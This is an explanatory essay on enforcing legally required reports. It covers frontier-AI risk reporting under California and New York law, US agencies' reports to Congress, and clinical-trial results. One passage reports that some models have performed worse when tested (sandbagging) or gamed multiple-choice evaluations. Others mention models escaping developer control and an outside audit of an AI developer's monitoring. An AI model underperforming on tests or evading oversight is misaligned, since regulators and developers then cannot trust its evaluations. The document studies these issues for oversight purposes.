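# Enforcing legally required AI safety reports

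## What a legally required report is and how it can fail

A mandated report is one that a law, or an order made under a law, requires someone to file or publish. Governments require these reports when another organisation holds facts they need. For example, a legislature needs to know how a department spent its money, a drug regulator needs the results of a trial, and a road safety agency needs to know about crashes. The filer is the company or agency that owes the report, and the receiving body is the legislature, regulator or office that should get it.

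Lawmakers have recently extended required reporting to artificial intelligence. In 2025, California and New York enacted laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report on the dangers of those models, and the European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August of that year (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). These duties are too new to have much of a record, but reports required under older duties often arrive late, incomplete, or not at all.

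### The models, and who knows about them

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains for many purposes, using large amounts of data and computing power. Chatbots and coding assistants run on foundation models, and the most capable foundation models are called frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, uses the terms this way. A statute needs a more precise definition than "most capable", so California's uses the amount of computing that went into training.

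A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of software-engineering tasks, for example, or questions whose answers would help somebody produce a pathogen, and records how well it does. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, for instance from a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could help novices make such weapons.

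The developer holds most of the evidence about these risks. Its staff know what data they trained the model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. An outsider cannot easily repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the leading companies also run systems in-house that are more capable than anything the public can use. Once a model is on sale, a regulator can learn something about it without the company's help, from users' complaints, researchers' tests and news coverage. None of these sources exist for a model that only employees use, which is the main concern of Kwon and Casper.

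A reporting duty gets information from the developer, who has the most of it, but the developer's knowledge is also limited. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology this new, which is partly why they want outside testers.

### One report from statute to reader

A company's engineers may use a new frontier model internally for months before any release. California's law requires the largest developers to send the state a confidential summary, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such internal use. Many people handle each summary, and it can go wrong at any stage.

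Legislators first shape a required report when they write the duty to file it. The US Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) finds that most reporting provisions specify the report's contents, who must submit it, who receives it, the deadline, and whether it is due once or repeatedly. Vague wording on any of these points leaves the filer room to interpret the duty. For example, California's law requires large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that the statute doesn't say how much use is extensive. The law also leaves each company to set out how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

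A report can be due on a calendar date or a set time after an event, such as thirty days after an agency waives a rule or fifteen days after an accident. A calendar date is predictable, and anyone can see when it has passed. A deadline tied to an event suits the circumstances better, but the body receiving the report may not know that the event has happened, and therefore that a report is due.

The company next has to gather its facts. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note that evaluations in which a model works through long tasks by itself need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. A team in a hurry may test less than it planned. Careful testing can also mislead. Models sometimes find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores, and in experiments some have performed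 worse when tested than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. The company can therefore report its results honestly and still give a wrong picture of the model.

Then people draft the text and clear it, and some material is removed in the process. Charnock and colleagues list the reasons a developer might have for withholding it. Figures on computing power could tip off competitors to a new training run, details of safeguards could help an attacker get round them, and an admission that models work with little human oversight could attract a regulator's attention. The last reason is a problem because regulators want to know when human oversight is limited. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence, but they concede that this cannot remove the worry about reputation. A reader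 who sees a blacked-out paragraph usually cannot tell whether it hides a trade secret or an embarrassment.

When the summary reaches the receiving body, a clerk should log it against a list of who must file which reports and when, but such a list may not exist. The Congressional Research Service knows of no complete inventory of the reports that federal agencies owe Congress, and it warns that an online archive of filed reports would not be a substitute, because it would omit reports that were never filed. New York's AI law requires large developers to register with the state. According to Kwon and Casper, California's law has no such register, which leaves officials to find out for themselves which companies the law covers.

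Someone should then check the report's contents, but Kwon and Casper write that the state gets a summary without the evaluation data behind it, and that the law gives officials no independent way to verify what the company wrote.

Finally, someone has to read the report and act on it, which takes staff and money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US government's cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. Some reports also never reach the right people within the institution that asked for them. When an agency addresses a report to Congress as a whole, it generally goes to one committee in each chamber, and other interested committees may never see it. Filers probably notice when nobody reads their reports and put less effort into the next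 one.

### Five failures

Each of these breakdowns leads to one of five failures: the report is not filed, late, incomplete (it lacks content the law requires), stale (it was filed on time but is no longer true of what it describes), or false (it was untrue when filed). The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example | Can the receiving body see it without outside evidence? |
|---|---|---|
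| Not filed | A developer has a serious accident with a model and tells nobody | Only if it knows that a report is due |
| Late | A summary due on 1 April arrives on 20 May | Yes, if the deadline is a calendar date |
| Incomplete | A risk summary omits the one evaluation that went badly | A missing chapter, yes; an omitted test result, no |
| Stale | The report on file describes January's model; engineers have retrained it since | No, unless a fixed date for an update has passed |
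| False | A company writes that staff review every change a model makes to its code, when they review a tenth | No |

Lateness is the easiest failure to see and often does the least damage. A false report on a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm and still appear to be in order, so officials who check only whether reports arrive on time will miss it.

A missing report is easy to spot when reports are due at regular intervals, but much harder to spot when they are due only after an accident, because a company that had no accidents would also send nothing. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

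An out-of-date report is a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects, because the best systems become markedly more capable from month to month. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, with new training, new tools and new tasks. By March it may be able to do considerably more. If the company judged each small change immaterial, it never had a duty to disclose. The January assessment then stands until the next quarterly summary, although nobody has lied or, possibly, broken the law.

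The clearest precedents for falsehood come from public statements rather than mandated reports. Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while from 1954 the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with good accuracy, but the company kept calling such projections speculative. Much of the internal evidence in both industries became public late, in the tobacco case through lawsuits. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure needs independent verification because a company can distort what it discloses.

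### Ways of checking a report

The easiest check is a completeness review, in which an official compares the report with the list of contents in the statute. This reveals missing chapters, but it reveals a missing result only if the official knows that the company ran the test. It does not detect false statements in the chapters that are included.

Checking a report requires someone to examine what it describes. In an inspection, the regulator's own staff do this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities with live access to monitoring data, which Kwon and Casper contrast with the thin summaries that AI regulators get. In an independent audit, a body independent of the filer does the examination. Congress has a version of this in some statutes, which require an agency's report to go to the Comptroller General as well, who must then assess it and report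 back.

AI companies have voluntarily allowed a little outside auditing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and Anthropic gave it existing internal documents and answered its questions. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. This is good evidence that outsiders can find things that insiders missed. But Anthropic chose to give METR access, and the companies that most need an audit may be the least willing to do so. An audit's value also depends on how much time and access the auditors had, who paid them and whether they may publish their findings.

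Whistleblowers can expose omissions and lies that a review of documents would miss, because they know what the company left out. But this depends on an employee recognising the problem, realising that it is legally relevant and accepting the risk to their career. The law may also not protect that employee. Many existing laws protect people who report violations of law, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

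Public comparison costs the state almost nothing. Researchers and journalists compare published reports with each other, or test a model and see whether the results match its report. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index systematically scored 14 major developers on what they made public, and they averaged 31% on measures to reduce risk. This method only works for published reports, so it can't be used to check California's confidential quarterly summaries.

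### Sanctions and the expected penalty

Finding a failure achieves little without a sanction. The mildest sanction is public notice, where the receiving body publishes the names of filers that have not complied. A daily fine suits late reports because it grows until the report arrives. A fine per violation punishes each breach separately, so the total depends on how violations are counted. For example, a report that omits nine test results could be counted as one violation or nine. A fine set as a share of turnover scales with the company, so even a very large firm cannot treat it as trivial.

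Other sanctions take away something the filer wants. In one example from the Congressional Research Service, Congress barred the Army from spending more than half of its money for upgrading M113 vehicles until it submitted a report on its strategy. Where a business needs a licence, the regulator can suspend it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, similarly proposed to ban the release of an AI model if its developer had not complied. Kwon and Casper point out that such a ban doesn't affect a model that never leaves the company. Criminal liability for false statements can reach the individual who signed the report, but a prosecutor normally has to prove that the signer knew the statement was untrue.

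What a sanction is worth as a deterrent depends on how likely it is. The expected penalty for a breach is

expected penalty = *p* × *F*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch the breach and punish it, and *F* is the size of the sanction. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, offers this as a first approximation: a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters like a certain loss of $100. Both parts of *p* matter. An agency that spots every late report and never fines anyone has a *p* of zero.

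Enforcement costs money, so governments accept catching only some offenders, and raising fines can look cheaper than hiring more inspectors. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, the textbook rule for risk-neutral filers is that the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, *h*/*p*, so that the expected fine equals the harm. Stigler saw a limit to raising fines. A thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars "had just as well take $5,000", so punishments have to rise with the offence to give offenders a reason to stop at a small one.

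Suppose a law sets the same fine for failing to file a report and for filing one that omits a bad test result. Officials will notice a missing report far more often than an omission, so a missing report carries a higher expected penalty. A company with something to hide therefore does best by filing a thin report on time. Raising the fine for both offences doesn't change this. To change it, the state has to fine omissions more heavily or get better at finding them, and finding them requires people with access to the company's evidence.

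We also can't assume that enforcers will want to look. Stigler complained that agencies justify their budgets by counting activity. In his example, the Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants for truthful labels on furs and textiles in fiscal 1966 and settled 213 cases, but nobody could judge from those figures whether it had done enough. Nor could anyone judge an office's enforcement of safety reports by counting the reports in its files.

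## Reports that US agencies owe Congress

The US Congress has required federal departments to report to it since 1789. These departments are not a close match for AI companies, because they are part of the government and Congress disciplines them through budgets and hearings rather than fines. But they show what happens when a legislature orders thousands of reports without keeping a full list of them. California will have the same arrangement on a small scale from January 2027, when its agencies begin to owe yearly reports under the state's AI law.

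### From the statute to the committee

An agency is legally required to report to Congress only if a statute requires it. Committees also request reports in the documents that accompany bills, but these requests have no legal force unless a statute adopts their wording by reference, as Marchsteiner (2021) explains in *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress*. An agency may comply anyway, to stay on good terms with the committee that oversees it.

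Counting only statutes, the Congressional Research Service found more than 3,000 reporting requirements in the laws of the 115th Congress (2017–2018). Some required notice of a decision, and others a description of past activity, a plan or a study. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, for example, set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to review advances in the field and send recurring reports, with recommendations, to Congress and the President. Legislators who disagree about giving the President a power can also compromise by granting it on condition that he tells them when he uses it.

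An agency's office for dealing with Congress usually tracks these duties and makes sure someone responds to them. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) that procedures varied widely between agencies. Agencies often failed to recognise that they owed a report, partly because Congress had no standard wording for the duty. Reports that the President had to submit also needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the President's office that prepares the federal budget. OMB checked that the text didn't contradict the administration's policy but did not check it against what the statute required, so a report could pass with a required chapter missing.

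The agency then delivers paper copies to the House and the Senate, which refer them to committees. The *Congressional Record*, the official daily account of proceedings, lists each delivery but not reports sent straight to a committee, according to Young and Halpern (2023), in *"Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act" Implementation Guidance*. The Clerk of the House also publishes a yearly list of the reports due to Congress. It includes only reports that a statute sends to the House or Senate, which leaves out many thousands that agencies owe to committees, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach*. The agencies keep their own lists but do not publish them.

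### The audit of 1981

GAO counted 2,680 reporting requirements in fiscal 1980. They produced about 4,000 reports a year at a cost of more than $80 million, or roughly $20,000 each, by the agencies' unverified estimates. Congress could not find out whether it had received every report it asked for, because no office had a complete list of the requirements and nobody systematically followed up on missing reports. Nobody tracked whether the reports that arrived were used, either.

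GAO measured lateness for 1,132 reports due in fiscal 1979 by comparing each due date with the date the House recorded the report's arrival. Half were more than 180 days late, 17% were 91 to 180 days late, and 11% were 31 to 90 days late. The other 22% came within 30 days of the deadline. These figures depend on receipt records that GAO called inadequate, so some reports may have reached a reader before the House logged them. The figures also leave out 868 reporting duties, because nothing was due that year or because the deadline depended on an event that GAO couldn't date. GAO did not assess the reports' contents, so it could not say how many were incomplete.

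Congress was partly to blame, because some statutes called for reports "from time to time" or "whenever appropriate" without setting a deadline. A general law makes annual reports with no stated date due at the start of each session of Congress, but GAO doubted that agencies followed it.

GAO proposed a single shared inventory. Each agency would regularly receive a list of the reports coming due, the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate would log the reports received, and committees would follow up on missing ones. Everyone GAO consulted agreed that Congress needed such a system, but they were less willing to run it. The Secretary of the Senate replied that his office had no staff to search new laws for reporting duties and that monitoring was the committees' job. OMB wrote that it should not be routinely involved in checking whether agencies met their schedules.

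GAO now lists all of these recommendations as closed and not implemented, because it decided to stop maintaining the database of reporting duties and could not follow up without it. Although GAO had argued for a better list, its decision left Congress without the most complete one it had, which also covered reports to committees.

### Measuring the gap in 2026

Congress tried again in December 2022 with the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act. An agency that has sent a report to Congress must now send an electronic copy to the Government Publishing Office (GPO) between 30 and 60 days later, and GPO publishes it in an online repository. Agencies began depositing reports in October 2023, and the repository held 128 at its launch, according to GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports Submitted by Agencies Now Available*. The total passed 500 in October 2024 and 1,000 in 2026, when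 GPO counted 90 contributing agencies.

The collection's growth doesn't show how many reports are missing. Measuring that requires comparing the reports deposited with those required, but the two official sources share no common identifier. Dave Zvenyach, a government technology specialist, attempted the comparison in the Congressional Data Coalition's *Who is complying with the CMRA?* (July 2026).

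He began with the Clerk's list, a 476-page PDF in which most of the text runs sideways. A program extracted 3,297 duties, each with the agency responsible, the statute and the due date. The layout caused errors that could easily have been mistaken for findings. Six pages ran upright, and a program that expected sideways text missed them. Those pages held 47 duties, including all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, so without a correction the commission would have seemed to owe Congress no reports.

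Next he tried to match the 1,057 filings in the repository to those duties. His first method compared the legal citations on each side and used language models to judge doubtful cases. It matched only 22% of the filings, because few had a usable citation. He then had a language model search all the duties listed for each filing's agency and propose the one that the filing fulfilled. Conventional software checked each proposal for shared citations, shared words and the right agency. A second pass searched across agencies, because the Clerk's list sometimes puts a duty under the wrong one, such as a report by the agency that runs Medicare listed under the Social Security Administration. These changes raised the share of matched filings to 62%.

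| Count | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the Clerk's list | 3,297 | |
| Duties with at least one matched deposit | 266 | 8% of duties |
| Filings in the repository | 1,057 | |
| Filings matched to a duty | 659 | 62% of filings |
| Filings that match nothing on the list | 395 | 37% of filings |

The last two counts leave three filings unexplained. A bigger uncertainty is the 426 matches that a language model proposed, which Zvenyach still plans to verify. When he asked a model to recall which statute required a report, it was right in one of the eight cases he checked, and he barred such answers from the process. The Congressional Data Coalition has summarized the result by saying that GPO has received less than a third of the required reports. That fraction divides filings by duties, although several filings can match the same duty and 395 match none on the list. The number of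 duties with a deposit, 266, is the better measure.

Agencies didn't necessarily ignore the other 92% of duties, many of which fall outside the Act. The Act covers reports to the House or Senate however old the statute is, but it covers reports to committees only if Congress created the duty on or after 23 December 2022. It exempts intelligence agencies, inspectors general and any report that a statute sends to the committees on armed services, appropriations, intelligence or foreign affairs, and Young and Halpern let each agency decide whether an exemption applies. Other duties may not have come due since deposits began, because they depend on an event that hasn't happened. In GAO's sample from 1979, more than two-fifths of the duties dropped out because they weren't due that year or GAO couldn't establish when they were due.

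An agency may also have delivered its report to Congress without sending the copy to GPO, so a report missing from the repository may still have been written. The measurement also didn't cover whether the original reports reached Congress on time. It does indicate that most of the duties that plausibly called for a deposit had none, under every reading of the Act's scope that Zvenyach tried, from a strict one to the broadest possible.

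The exemptions also limit what outsiders can learn about the government's own use of AI. If a defence authorisation act orders the Pentagon to report on its AI systems to the armed services committees, the Pentagon doesn't have to deposit the report in the repository, so outsiders can't tell from its absence there whether it was late.

The 395 unmatched filings may be the more useful finding, since they are evidence of faults in the list rather than in the agencies' reporting. They reduce to 298 possible gaps. In 68 of these, the Clerk's document omits the statute that the filing cites. One such statute is the law cited for *The Condition of Education*, the Education Department's best-known statistical report. Another 58 could be matches that the method missed, and checking the other 172 would require reading the letters that accompanied the reports. Four bodies that filed reports, among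 them the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, don't appear on the list, so an official using it to check for missing reports would not know to ask them for one.

### Ninety late agreements

The best recent evidence of late reporting comes from a single duty that Congress told GAO to audit. Since 1972 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to tell Congress about international agreements that the President does not submit to the Senate as treaties. Congress passed the act after discovering that the executive branch had made military agreements without Congress's knowledge. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 extended the duty to important non-binding agreements and made the reports monthly. The department must now report each agreement twice, once after signature and again after it takes effect.

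GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) checked the 311 agreements that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department had reported 90 of them late at one or both points, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Officials concluded one agreement on 4 November 2024 and should have reported it by the end of December, but Congress did not hear of it until the end of March. The true record could be worse, because the 311 exclude any agreements that the department never reported.

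The causes were mostly mundane. Any agency that concludes an agreement has 15 days to send it to the State Department's treaty office, and agencies often missed that deadline. Some were waiting for a translation or for a signed paper copy from the foreign government, and in other cases the person responsible had left. Some documents were delayed in the mail, and the treaty office also made mistakes. The department could not track where the delays arose because its database did not record which agency had concluded an agreement or when the agency had sent it in. Staff had to search their records by hand to tell GAO that 19 agencies accounted for the 90 late reports.

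GAO also found incomplete reports. The law requires a detailed description of the legal authority for each agreement. For non-binding agreements, the State Department instead used a standard paragraph about the President's constitutional power over foreign affairs, and it didn't ask other agencies for anything more specific. Because the field always contained text, a check for blank fields would not have caught the problem.

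The department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations. One that it rejected would have had agencies confirm periodically that they had submitted everything or had nothing to submit. This would easily distinguish agencies with nothing to report from those that forgot, but the department called the idea unreasonable. According to Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, the department also objected that nobody had asked for such confirmation for its 500 other mandated reports. Hollis, who once worked in the treaty office, thinks decades of late reporting justify asking for it here. He also argues that disclosure has worsened since GAO's review period ended, though part of his evidence comes from a lawsuit brought by Lawfare, the outlet that published his article.

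### Means of pressure

Congress has rarely acted when the State Department reported agreements late. In 1978 it required the President to explain every late agreement in a yearly report. It later barred the government from spending money to carry out any agreement that had missed the deadline, but only in fiscal years 1988, 1989 and 2005 through 2007, a total of five years in more than half a century.

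Neither measure solved the problem. Studies that GAO cites found that agreements were often reported late between 1976 and 1999 and between 2006 and 2013, which includes most of the years when the spending bans applied. The yearly explanations ended in May 2000 under a law meant to eliminate unneeded reports. According to Hollis, the bans were unpleasant for the department's lawyers but did too little to secure real oversight. He attributes the continuing delays to incentives, since officials advance their careers by negotiating agreements, not by reporting them.

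Withholding money works differently when Congress makes the report a condition of funding from the start. In 2017 the State Department could not commit certain funds for Central America until it had given the appropriations committees a multi-year spending plan. An older law required the Defense Secretary to notify Congress of any reserve-forces building that would cost more than $175,000, then wait 30 days before spending anything. Nobody has to track a deadline in these cases, because an agency that wants the money has a reason to file. The method suits plans and notices, which come before something the agency wants to do. It is harder to use for a report on an accident or a failed programme, because the agency has already had what it wanted. The method also ensures only that the agency files a document, so a committee still has to read it to judge its quality.

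Congress can also press for late reports less formally. A committee can call an official to a hearing, and a senator can delay a nominee's confirmation until a report arrives. But committees have limited time and many other grievances to pursue, and someone must first notice that a report is late. The 2022 amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act addressed this second problem by requiring GAO to audit the State Department every three years for nine years. Before the first audit, the department didn't know which agencies sent in their agreements late.

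### Obsolete reports and the case for delay

Agencies have a reasonable defence for late reports. Many reporting duties have no end date, so they continue after the programme has ended or the concern behind them has passed. The Clerk's list grew from 197 recurring duties in 1930 to 1,566 in 1980. If a department has too few people to write every report on time, it makes sense to delay the ones nobody reads.

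Congress has accepted part of this argument. A 1980 law abolished 53 reporting duties and changed 41 others, and a law that took effect in 2011 created a standing process for finding more duties to abolish or change. Agencies must review their reports every year, consult the committees that receive them and propose changes to those that are outdated or duplicate another report. OMB collects the proposals for Congress. GAO's *Federal Reports* (2017) counted 523 new proposals from 32 agencies between 2012 and 2016, most of them to abolish a duty. In 2014 Congress abolished or changed 51 duties, but only 34 of those had come through this process. Agencies resubmitted 265 proposals in 2016.

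So agencies do have grounds for complaining that Congress is slow to release them from reporting duties, but they and OMB were not diligent either. The law required a list every year in the President's budget. OMB instead put one on a website every other year, reasoning that reporting duties don't change much. Its emailed instructions also did not match the requirement that agencies review their complete list of reports, and OMB staff admitted to GAO that this could have led agencies to miss candidates. A 2024 law now requires agencies to name the reports they consider outdated or duplicative in the budget documents they send to Congress.

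An agency that proposes abolishing a report may want to avoid exposure, so its proposal doesn't prove that the report is useless. The process therefore requires the agency to consult the committee concerned and leaves the decision to Congress. An agency that quietly files late judges the report's value alone, and Congress can't tell whether the delayed report is useless or embarrassing to the agency.

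The evidence on lateness also fits the defence poorly. If agencies were choosing sensibly, the reports that Congress most wanted would tend to arrive on time. GAO's figures for 1979 don't sort reports by importance, so they can't test this. The Case-Zablocki reports are a better test, because Congress had widened that reporting duty less than a year before GAO's review period began and clearly still wanted the information. The State Department was still late with 29% of them. The officials GAO interviewed blamed the post, staff turnover and clerical errors, and none described a decision to put more important reports first.

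## Clinical trial results: a daily fine that was rarely used

Congress uses budgets and hearings to discipline federal departments that report late. For clinical trials it created a heavier sanction, a fine of thousands of dollars a day for sponsors that don't report their results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, can seek these fines but had not fined anyone by July 2026. Many sponsors are companies reporting on products they hope to sell, so a bad result can cost them money, as a bad safety finding could cost an AI developer.

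### What a trial's sponsor owes

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. Doctors who see only the trials that went well will overestimate how well a treatment works. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 therefore requires sponsors to submit their results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that the National Library of Medicine runs. A sponsor is the organisation or person that starts and controls a trial, such as a drug company or a university.

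The duty covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs, devices or biological products, provided the trial has some connection to the United States. It excludes Phase 1 trials, which are usually the first small safety tests in people, and small feasibility studies of devices. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026) lists what the sponsor must submit, all of it in tables: how many participants entered and left the trial, their characteristics at the start, the results for each primary and secondary outcome, and any harmful events. The primary outcome is the measurement the trial was mainly designed to make.

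Results are due one year after the "primary completion date", the day the last participant is examined for the primary outcome. When a deadline depends on an event, the receiving body is normally unsure whether a report is due. The law avoids this problem by requiring sponsors to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and to keep its dates accurate, so anyone can work out from the registry when the results are due. A sponsor also can't excuse a missing report by claiming that its own entry was wrong, because the law holds it to the dates it gave.

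Sponsors can postpone the deadline with a certificate of delay if the FDA hasn't yet approved the product, or hasn't approved the new use that the trial tested. They can also ask for an extension for good cause. In September 2019, certificates covered 666 trials, about 14% of those whose results would otherwise have been due.

After a sponsor submits a trial's results, the National Library of Medicine reviews their quality and can return them with comments for the sponsor to address. If a trial has no public results, the sponsor may never have submitted them, or may still be correcting them after review.

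For ten years sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the 2007 law covered. A federal rule that took effect on 18 January 2017 settled most of these disagreements by tying the criteria to specific registry fields, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. But the rule also excused sponsors from reporting the results of older trials if the FDA had not approved the product by the time the trial ended. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, and others challenged this exemption in court. In February 2020, a federal judge in New York held in *Seife v. HHS* that the law required those results if the FDA later approved the product. According to the drug-development consultancy Certara, sponsors whose records had complied could now be in breach. The ruling added about a decade of older trials to the backlog.

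### How many trials report

The most detailed measurement of compliance is *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, which DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre published in *The Lancet* in 2020. They downloaded the entire registry at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019 and used a program to apply the 2017 rule's criteria to every entry. Of 316,342 registered trials, the law covered only about 21,500, and most of those were not yet due to report. The researchers excluded trials when missing data made it unclear whether results were due, so they probably undercounted breaches. That left 4,209 trials whose results were due.

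| Trials due by 16 September 2019 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted results on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted results late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Had submitted nothing | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The median trial took 424 days to submit, 59 days over the limit. The share reporting on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

After adjusting for factors such as treatment type and trial phase, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had, and about 1.6 times the odds of reporting at all. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that three times as many companies complied.) But company trials that had missed the deadline were more likely to stay unreported. Trials run by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported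 on time.

Experience made a bigger difference than the type of sponsor. The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for the smallest sponsors. This fits the view of Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers in the field, that missing results usually come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion about who was responsible for reporting (*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, 2026). Sometimes the sponsor no longer exists. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) adds slow data cleaning and poor coordination with the contractors and hospitals that run trials. Large companies can hire staff to prevent these problems, which a doctor running a single trial usually can't do.

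Marty Makary, who led the FDA until 2026, gave a less charitable explanation, accusing companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The *Lancet* study can't show whether he was right, because it recorded whether results were in the registry but did not compare favourable results with unfavourable ones. Results from overdue company trials tend to stay missing, which could be because some companies were hiding failures or because some had gone bankrupt. The study also did not assess the quality of the results, although earlier research had found that results in the registry were often more complete than those in journals.

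In its newest analysis, announced in April 2026, the FDA found that 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to owe results had submitted none. That is down from 36.2% in 2019, but sponsors may not have changed their behaviour. In September 2019 no trial under the new rule had been overdue for more than about 20 months, whereas by 2026 some sponsors had had eight years to file late. The share with no results would probably have fallen as the trials aged, even if sponsors had become no more punctual. The FDA also selected its trials by its own method and did not announce what share had reported on time, so we don't know whether that share has risen from 40.9%.

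### From a letter to a fine

The FDA first sends the sponsor a preliminary notice of noncompliance, or pre-notice, describing what seems to be missing and requesting it within 30 days. Staff then review the trial again, and if they conclude that the sponsor has broken the law, the FDA issues and publishes a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor has another 30 days to comply. If it doesn't, the FDA "generally intends to seek civil money penalties", according to 2020 guidance reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

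According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020), the fine is up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day that the violation continues after the second 30-day period. Inflation adjustments have since raised the daily maximum to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig. A sponsor that remained in violation for a year after that second period could therefore owe about $5.5 million for one trial.

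The daily fine can't start until the FDA has issued a formal notice, so a sponsor that is three years late but has never received one owes no daily fines. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019, but collecting that much would have required the FDA to send its notices promptly.

FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* lists the pre-notices the agency had sent by October 2024, with none dated between March 2016 and late February 2020. The FDA therefore did not send even this mildest form of letter during the first two years in which results were due under the new rule. It sent 38 in the first nine months of 2024. Wicks and Clissold put the total at 232 between 2013 and April 2026.

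As of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed only eight formal notices, with no fine recorded for any of them. Comparing that page with the list of pre-notices shows how long the FDA took to go from pre-notice to formal notice in the seven cases with dates.

| Recipient | Pre-notice | Formal notice | Months between | Response letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | July 2020 | April 2021 | 9 | December 2021 |
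| Accuitis | October 2020 | July 2021 | 9 | May 2022 |
| A physician | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 | December 2021 |
| Ocugen | July 2021 | April 2022 | 9 | August 2022 |
| Light Sciences Oncology | February 2022 | July 2023 | 17 | November 2023 |
| FADOI Foundation | September 2023 | December 2024 | 15 | September 2025 |
| Mezzion Pharma | December 2023 | January 2026 | 25 | None listed |

A sponsor that ignored its first letter had at least nine months before the formal notice, and the last of these cases took more than two years. The response letters came between 108 and 304 days after the notices. If they mark the end of each case, some sponsors may have missed the second 30-day deadline by months without being fined, though they could have filed their results well before the letter. More than five months after its notice, Mezzion had no response letter on the page and had not been fined.

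The FDA wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). If both letters are formal notices, the total number of notices is ten.

The fine could reach millions, but the FDA has never imposed one, so judging by that record, the expected penalty has been zero. Otherwise, a formal notice only brings bad publicity and takes up lawyers' time.

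### Public lists and grant money

With so little official enforcement, DeVito and colleagues built a public tracker, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* It names each overdue trial, counts the days since the deadline and ranks sponsors, including universities, by how much they have reported. It also adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The tracker was still receiving regular updates in November 2026. It is cheap to run because the registry is public and deadlines can be calculated from data the sponsors entered.

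There is little evidence that the tracker alone has raised compliance. Its creators put their method online in February 2018, and the share of trials reporting on time stayed flat from July 2018 until their study ended in September 2019. The share might have fallen without the tracker, but any improvement was too small to show up in the overall figure.

Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), which campaigns for access to medicines, has also used the tracker's data to press sponsors directly, contacting 39 with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports an average rise in compliance of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Several institutions improved markedly, but others did not change or got worse. A rise that small over a few months could easily come from sponsors filing overdue results they would have filed anyway, and UAEM was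 assessing its own campaign.

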